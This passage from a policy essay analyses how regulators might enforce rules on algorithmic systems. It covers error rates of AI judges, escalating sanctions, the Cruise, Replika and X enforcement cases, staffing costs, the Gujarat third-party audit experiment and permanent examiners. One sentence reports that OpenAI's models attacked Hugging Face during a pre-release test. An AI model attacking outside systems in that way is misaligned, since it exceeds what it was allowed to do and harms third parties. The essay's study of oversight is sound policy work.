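These results don't show what a much larger model could do, and the best models of late 2026 would very probably score higher. But even a good judge's flags can be mostly wrong when violations are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 letters break the rules, and a judge is right 95% of the time about both the letters that break them and the letters that comply. It will flag nine or ten of the bad letters and about 50 compliant ones, so about five out of six flags will be wrong. That is acceptable if a person reads the flagged letters, because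 reading about 60 is much better than reading all 1,000. It would be reckless to suspend a lender automatically on such evidence.

A regulator that wants to use an AI judge should first test it on several hundred cases that lawyers have decided, repeat the test with the questions in a different order, and test again whenever the judge's model changes. It should calculate approval rates directly from the data rather than use the judge.

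### From an alarm to a sanction

An alarm means that something has changed, which justifies only asking a question. The regulator needs a series of responses that become more severe as the evidence gets stronger. For the invented lender, the series could look like this.

| Step | Evidence the regulator needs | How the lender may contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | One alarm | By answering, with records |
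| Demand for a written explanation | An answer that doesn't fit the records, or a second alarm | By showing another cause, such as a change in who applies |
| Targeted audit | A gap that the explanation doesn't account for | By disputing the scope before the independent adjudicator |
| Correction order | A cause that somebody has demonstrated, for example by rerunning applications | By producing its own rerun or proposing another repair |
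| Restriction | Harm that continues, and knowledge of where it occurs | By showing that a narrower limit would be enough |
| Suspension | Serious harm that nothing narrower would stop in time, and a safe way to manage without the system | At an urgent hearing, which may follow the suspension |
| Fine | Proof of a breach, its duration and the lender's responsibility for it | By seeing the file, replying in writing and appealing to a court |

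Restriction is often the most useful step. The regulator could order the lender to have loan officers handle only the 60 daily applications from the faulty supplier. At 20 minutes each, that is 20 hours of work a day, compared with about 333 hours if the whole system were suspended.

The regulator needn't take the steps in order. A fine for past conduct does not protect people now, so a regulator may suspend a system first and take a year to decide on the fine. Where harm is irreversible, it may have to suspend on weaker evidence and hear the operator afterwards. It should then set an early date for that hearing, because a mistaken suspension harms the operator.

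The EU's Digital Services Act gives the European Commission a similar series of escalating steps for the largest platforms. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, describes requests for information, a formal investigation, a preliminary finding, and a final decision that can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover and orders to change the platform's practices. A platform can settle earlier by making binding commitments, and one that ignores a final decision faces further fines for each day of delay. A ban is very hard to obtain because it essentially requires the platform to have refused to remove illegal content, and a court must be involved.

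A company sees the case against it when the Commission issues a preliminary finding. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission accused Meta on 3 December 2026 of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, and invited it to examine the investigation file and reply in writing. Part of the evidence came from Meta's own first four yearly risk assessments, through which the Commission said the risk had stayed largely unchanged. Regular reports can show, as a single report can't, that a company knew about a problem and did little about it.

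These rights are fair, but honouring them takes time. The Commission had opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024, more than two and a half years earlier. If a final decision on the lender's broken feed took that long, the system would wrongly refuse over 14,000 people. The lower steps matter so much because a lender that answers a query in two days and repairs the feed in another two does not reach the upper ones.

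### Cruise and the missing part of a video

A California regulator went almost straight to its most severe sanctions when it suspended Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

Officials from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met Cruise the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. It received the full recording on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate the matter later found that employees had meant to rely on the recording to show what had happened, had trouble with their internet connection while playing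 it to officials, and did not mention the dragging aloud.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect and no end date. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test its cars with a human driver on board.

The second reason probably ruled out a milder response, because a regulator can set a narrow limit only if it trusts the operator's account of where the danger lies. Cruise updated the software in 950 cars that November to change how they behave after a crash, and in another case an order to make that change might have been enough.

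One terrible crash hardly moves an average over millions of miles, so better statistics would not have helped. For events like this, regulators need a rule requiring operators to send the complete record within hours. An interface that delivered the recording automatically would also have prevented the argument about what officials saw in the meeting. As it was, driverless taxis kept running for three weeks after the crash.

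### Replika and the harm of withdrawal

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American developer of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika is a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. The authority was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable people, and the app had no real way of checking users' ages. Unlike Cruise's passengers, who could take another taxi, Replika's users had no obvious substitute.

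Malgieri and Pasquale base their case for licences partly on users' distress after the order, but their evidence for that distress is less direct than they suggest. They cite a Vice article from that February about users in crisis after "sudden sexual rejection" by their chatbots. The developer had restricted erotic conversations for users around the world, while the Italian order concerned only users in Italy. The article shows that people suffer when a companion changes overnight, but not how much of that suffering the authority caused.

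Their concern about withdrawal is still valid, and it affects how a regulator should suspend such a system. The regulator could close the app to new users and to anyone who hasn't proved their age, and give existing adult users notice before anything else changes. It could also require the developer to let them keep their conversations and tell them where to find help. Italy's authority could not have prepared any of this because it had never licensed the system. In an emergency there may be no time for notice, but an operator can write the suspension plan before launch, when nobody yet depends on the product.

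The fine came much later. In 2025 the authority ordered Luka to pay €5 million, more than two years after the block.

### Fines for withholding data

A regulator that depends on operators' data also needs to be able to penalise those that withhold it. The clearest recent example is the European Commission's €120 million fine against X. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches of transparency duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA): X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, its public archive of advertisements was incomplete and unreliable, and the company obstructed researchers' access to public data.

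In this decision, the Commission fined X for making it hard to investigate questions such as whether it spread illegal content. It did not accuse X of spreading such content. The fine was far below the €550 million that AliExpress was fined in July 2026 for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the largest fine under the Act so far. Two fines on companies of different sizes can't establish a pattern, but if the fine for hiding data is usually lower than the fine for the violations the data would reveal, a company has a reason to hide the data.

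The fine alone did not secure access to X's data. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to deal with the advertising archive and researchers' access. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission accepted X's plan for the archive and researchers' access in July 2026. X promised to screen researchers' applications faster, make access free, and stop using its terms to forbid eligible researchers from automatically collecting public data.

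An independent auditor will check the changes, and X must carry out any recommendations. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered the audit arrangements, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to implement it. By the end of that period, more than three years will have passed since the investigation began. X is also contesting the fine, and the United States has said it will join the effort to overturn it, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

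Courts can delay disclosure as well as penalties. Peers recounts that Amazon won a temporary order excusing it from publishing information about its advertisers while it challenged its status under the Act. The EU's highest court overturned the order on appeal. Amazon later lost the main case in the lower court and has appealed.

For the hypothetical lender, the presumption in the access clause can take effect within about two and a half weeks, sooner than a fine. The lender then has more to lose by withholding group B's records than by handing them over, unless the records are even worse than the regulator presumes.

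Fines may also come after the evidence is gone. Rijo reports that the European Commission's draft rules would give the AI Office five years to fine a company, and that any of six investigative steps would restart this period, up to a limit of ten years. The AI Act only requires operators to keep logs for six months, so an operator could face a fine in 2032 for decisions whose records it lawfully deleted in 2028, and neither side could then prove what the system had done.

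## Staff, money and the choice of auditors

Every step from a first query to a fine takes officials' time, and someone has to pay for it. Regulators also have to decide whether to use their own inspectors or private auditors, and who should choose and pay the private ones.

### What regulators have now

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted that in March 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. By 17 June, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine countries had named both authorities the Act requires, one to supervise AI systems and one to approve outside assessors. Twelve had partly completed the process, and six had named neither authority.

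Naming an authority is much easier than staffing one. Ireland assigned the supervision of AI systems to 15 existing bodies, and the institute's list doesn't show how many of them employ anyone who could test a credit-scoring system. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives these bodies more time to hire.

Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before the office gained its powers over general-purpose models. The office has struggled to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two employees left for Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025.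 It puts the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million with which the British institute started.

Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in the office's compliance and safety units alone. Eight think tanks asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). This short Czech report predicts that enforcement will depend mostly on complaints until the team grows. New York City's experience with hiring tools suggests that complaints would be a poor substitute for inspections.

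The team that enforces the Digital Services Act is much better funded, because the largest platforms and search engines pay for it. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the work covered by their fee in 2025 at about 138 full-time posts. The team supervised 24 services at the end of that year, so it had nearly six posts for each. In 2025 the Commission also sent more than 80 requests for information, issued seven preliminary findings and imposed the Act's first fine.

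The Commission's work cost €42.6 million, which was €15.7 million less than forecast, partly because new staff arrived later than planned even though the Commission had the money to hire them.

Each company's fee depends on how many people in the EU use its services in an average month. The Commission charged €54.8 million in 2025 to pay for the following year's work. Every company paid on time, but several are fighting the fee in court. On 10 September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission had put its method for counting users in those decisions, but the law required a delegated act, a more formal kind of EU rule.

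The judges found no error in the duty to pay, so they kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after their judgments become final. This gives the Commission time to adopt the method properly. By March 2026, both judgments were under appeal and nine more challenges to fee decisions were pending. A regulator that wants lenders to pay for their own supervision should set the fee formula in law before it starts charging them.

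### A budget for 200 systems

Suppose a regulator supervises 200 systems, and each employee has 1,600 working hours a year. If a full audit takes 300 hours, auditing every system once a year requires

200 × 300 ÷ 1,600 = 37.5,

or about 38 staff. Now suppose the regulator uses live interfaces instead. Each system raises 12 alarms a year, and an official needs ten hours to investigate each one. This requires

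200 × 12 × 10 ÷ 1,600 = 15 staff

before anyone carries out a full audit. Live oversight seems to need less than half as many people, but fairly small changes to the assumptions can reverse the comparison.

| Change to the assumptions | Staff for audits | Staff for live oversight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 15 |
| Audits every three years | 12.5 | 15 |
| 30 hours to investigate an alarm | 37.5 | 45 |
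| One alarm per system each year leads to a full audit | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| 20 measures per system, each tested every night at the 5% level | 37.5 | 456 |

The full audits that follow alarms are the easiest part of the workload to overlook. The 200 systems raise 2,400 alarms a year. If more than 120 of these, or one in 20, lead to a full audit, live oversight needs more staff than auditing every system. Keeping one extra official on duty day and night also takes 8,760 hours a year, or about 5.5 staff.

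The Digital Services Act team's staff cost about €153,000 each in 2025, including overheads. At that rate, staff for the yearly audits would cost €5.7 million and staff for the alarms €2.3 million, a saving of €3.4 million. But the Commission spent slightly more on IT, outside experts and other running costs than on its staff. The saving would disappear if the software and storage for live oversight cost €3.4 million a year more than the auditors' tools, or about €17,000 per system. Such costs can easily exceed the forecast, as they did for the American audit trail for share trading.

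Audits can also find problems that no alarm would reveal, such as the missing filter records in Barcelona. A regulator could investigate the alarms and audit a fifth of the systems each year, which would take 22.5 staff on the original assumptions. It would then visit every operator once in five years, or sooner if the figures looked wrong.

### Who should do the work

A regulator that can't hire 38 people might use private auditors, and it could appoint them itself or let the operators choose them. It might instead place its own examiners permanently at the riskiest firms. In the next table, officials either spend ten hours reading each private audit report or repeat one audit in five, and each system with permanent examiners has two of them.

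| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Public staff for 200 systems | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public inspectors | The regulator, from taxes or fees | 37.5 | Too few qualified people apply |
| Private auditors hired by operators | Each operator | 1.25 to read reports | Strict auditors lose clients |
| Private auditors assigned by the regulator | The regulator chooses; operators pay into a common pool | 7.5 to repeat audits | Too few independent firms |
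| Attached examiners | The regulator, usually from fees | 400 | Examiners adopt the firm's point of view |

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes for high-risk industries in the United States. Public bodies did more of the work where the information was sensitive, checks were costly, the risk was uncertain or outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only judge the auditors.

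Based on this pattern, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies participate directly in safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private firms could check companies' governance and security and run black-box tests. Even with this division of work, a large jurisdiction such as the EU might need hundreds of public employees.

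The study describes who does the audits in each industry but does not measure which arrangement works best. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their staffing estimates are rough. Still, their reasoning suggests a sensible way to divide the audit work for the systems in this budget. A private firm can count a lender's approvals as well as an official can, if it has no reason to please the lender.

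### The experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had needed a yearly private audit since 1996. Each factory hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure water and air pollution, and report to both the factory and the regulator.

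On paper, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. Duflo and colleagues chose 233 of them at random for a new system with four features:

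1. The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever they reported. The researchers had raised the money for the pool.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

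The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked a sample of these factories too, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under each system.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Some 73% of the auditors' particle readings also fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. An auditor who wanted to protect a client without attracting attention would choose numbers in that range.

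The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. It did not end them, and 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at factories that had not chosen them than at factories that had, so the improvement can't be explained simply by better firms joining the new scheme.

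About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Most of the difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the result. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the average effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

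The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts and many of them remained over the limit. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

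Duflo and colleagues tested the four features together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers estimate a cost of around $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. The scheme ran for only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

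### What Gujarat implies for algorithm audits

Employers in New York and large platforms in Europe choose and pay their own auditors, so those auditors face the same conflict of interest as the ones in Gujarat. The experiment shows that term limits and the threat of losing a certificate may achieve little while the client hires the auditor, though it doesn't show that auditors in New York or Europe falsify results. The Digital Services Act lets an auditor stay with a platform for ten years, over three times as long as Gujarat's rules allowed.

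A very low price is a warning sign that an audit may be incomplete. If an auditor charges €5,000 for work that should take 300 hours, it would earn less than €17 an hour by doing all of it, so it has probably left something out. A regulator could make auditors report their fees and hours along with their findings, which would cost almost nothing.

Re-checking the lender's approval rates would be easier than re-checking a chimney's emissions, because pollution varies from day to day, while two auditors who count the same records by the same rules should get the same answer. But the colleges in Gujarat took their own samples. To be as independent, a second auditor of the lender would need evidence from outside the lender's log, such as applicants' refusal letters.

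The method fails when auditors have to make judgements, as they do about a platform's risk assessment. If their pay depended on agreeing with a second auditor, each would do best by guessing what the other would write. A regulator could still assign the auditors and pay them from a pool, but it would have to review their reasoning instead of scoring their accuracy.

Regulators also need to act on honest reports. Factories in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator punished the worst offenders. In New York, employers might ignore the worse figures that more truthful auditors would report.

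A regulator would need enough auditors to assign. Gujarat had several dozen certified firms, while a regulator of algorithms might find only a handful with the right skills, some of which also sell advice to the operators. Auditors also need time to learn a complicated system, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in such settings. For algorithms, three years might be a reasonable compromise between changing auditors regularly and limiting how often a new one has to learn the system.

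Large platforms in Europe already pay a supervisory fee into a common fund, but the European Commission spends it on its own work, and each platform hires its own auditor. If legislators raised the fee to cover the audits, the Commission could choose the auditors, who would no longer work for the platforms they audit.

### Examiners who stay with one firm

Bank supervisors follow the largest firms much more closely than any yearly auditor could. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank groups. Examiners like these read daily and weekly reports, meet managers regularly and can demand almost any document. Knowing a firm well and having the right to request information matter more than working on site. Some American examiners work inside the banks, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants, but British bank supervisors mostly work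 from their own offices.

Peter Wills, who studies AI regulation, proposed in 2025 that officials supervise the developers of frontier AI models in a similar way. These companies are complex, change quickly and have a lot of money at stake. A company can learn to write a good report if officials ask for the same standard one every year, but paperwork is less likely to satisfy an examiner who asks unexpected questions and remembers last month's answers.

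Some risk also arises before a product reaches the market, while the company is testing a model or using it for its own research. OpenAI's models, for example, were undergoing a test when they attacked Hugging Face. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a New York Times finding that enforcement was unclear in this case because the AI Act generally exempts testing before release. An attached examiner might have known about the test in advance, but only if the law had given them access to the company's internal work.

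The cost of permanent examiners would be manageable for the most capable models because so few companies develop them. Placing 20 examiners at each of six companies would take 120 people, about three times the staff of the AI Office's safety unit. Permanent examiners would be far too expensive for ordinary lenders, but a company that supplied credit scores to every bank in the country might justify a team of two or three.

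The main risk is capture, in which regulators come to serve the firms they supervise instead of the public. An examiner may hope for a job at the company, which can probably pay far more than the government. After years of meetings with clever and friendly engineers, an examiner may also come to share their view of which risks matter. Outsiders will struggle to notice either problem because examiners use their own judgement and most of what they learn is confidential.

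The risk that examiners will be too lenient may be greater in AI than in banking. Bank supervisors have agreed measures of risk, such as how much capital a bank holds against losses, so a colleague can see when an examiner has been too lenient. AI supervisors have no comparable measure of whether a frontier model is safe. Supporters of attached examiners reply, correctly, that the lack of a measure makes flexible judgement more necessary, but it also makes that judgement harder to check.

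Wills lists several remedies from other industries. Regulators can move examiners to another firm at least every five years, make them wait several years before working for a firm they supervised, and have outsiders review their work. Regulators can also examine one issue at every firm at the same time. But with five-year rotation, about three people in a team of 15 leave each year and take their knowledge of the firm with them.

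Comparing firms can also help examiners find risks that extend beyond a single firm. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics argued that examiners who concentrated on individual banks had neglected risks that spread between them. Examiners of lending algorithms could similarly miss a faulty data supplier shared by 20 lenders if each lender had its own examiner.

### Sharing scarce experts

The Data Ethics Commission wanted existing regulators to supervise algorithms in their own sectors, supported by a national competence centre with technical and legal expertise. A bank supervisor would still decide whether a lender had broken the law, but it could borrow a statistician from the centre to measure differences in outcomes between groups.

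Sharing specialists can save a lot when no single authority has enough work for one. If each of 15 authorities, the number Ireland has chosen, needed a machine learning expert for 300 hours a year, 15 separate experts would be idle most of the time. A shared centre could do the same 4,500 hours of work with three people, who would see many more systems than an expert at a single authority.

The European Commission already uses platforms' fees to buy some of its expertise. In 2025 it paid €1 million from these fees to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, part of its own research service, for technical support in investigations. It paid the EU's intellectual property office €5 million for advice on infringements.

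A shared centre can become a bottleneck, because three experts cannot help 15 authorities at once if a common component fails everywhere. The authorities need to agree in advance whose cases come first, preferably according to how quickly people are being harmed. Each authority also needs at least one employee who understands enough to ask the centre sensible questions, because a housing regulator without such a person may not realise that it has a case to send.

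### What small operators pay

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose an audit, a live interface and a supervisory fee together cost any lender €40,000 a year. A lender with 365,000 applications a year pays 11 cents per application, while a local lender with ten applications a day pays almost €11. The local lender may stop lending, or buy its scores from a dominant supplier that handles the paperwork.

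The small lender's audit is also less useful. The lender receives three applications a day from group B, or about 1,100 a year. Auditors need about 1,530 from each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point gap, so even a competent yearly audit would often miss one.

Exempting small lenders would solve the cost problem but leave their applicants without the protection of an audit, and a wrongful refusal harms them no less than it harms a large lender's applicants. It would be better to audit what the small lenders share. If 50 of them use the same supplier's score, the regulator can combine their records, which would contain about 55,000 applications from group B a year, and charge the supplier for the audit. This would reveal a fault in the score, though it could still miss one lender that had set its own threshold badly.

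For faults of that kind, each small lender could send monthly approval counts in a simple spreadsheet, as Rwanda's cooperatives do with their financial reports. The regulator could waive the live interface and the yearly audit, and charge its fee per application instead of per lender. If it spread the €2.3 million cost of investigating alarms over 20 million applications across all 200 systems, the fee would be about 12 cents per application, and the local lender would owe roughly €420 a year.
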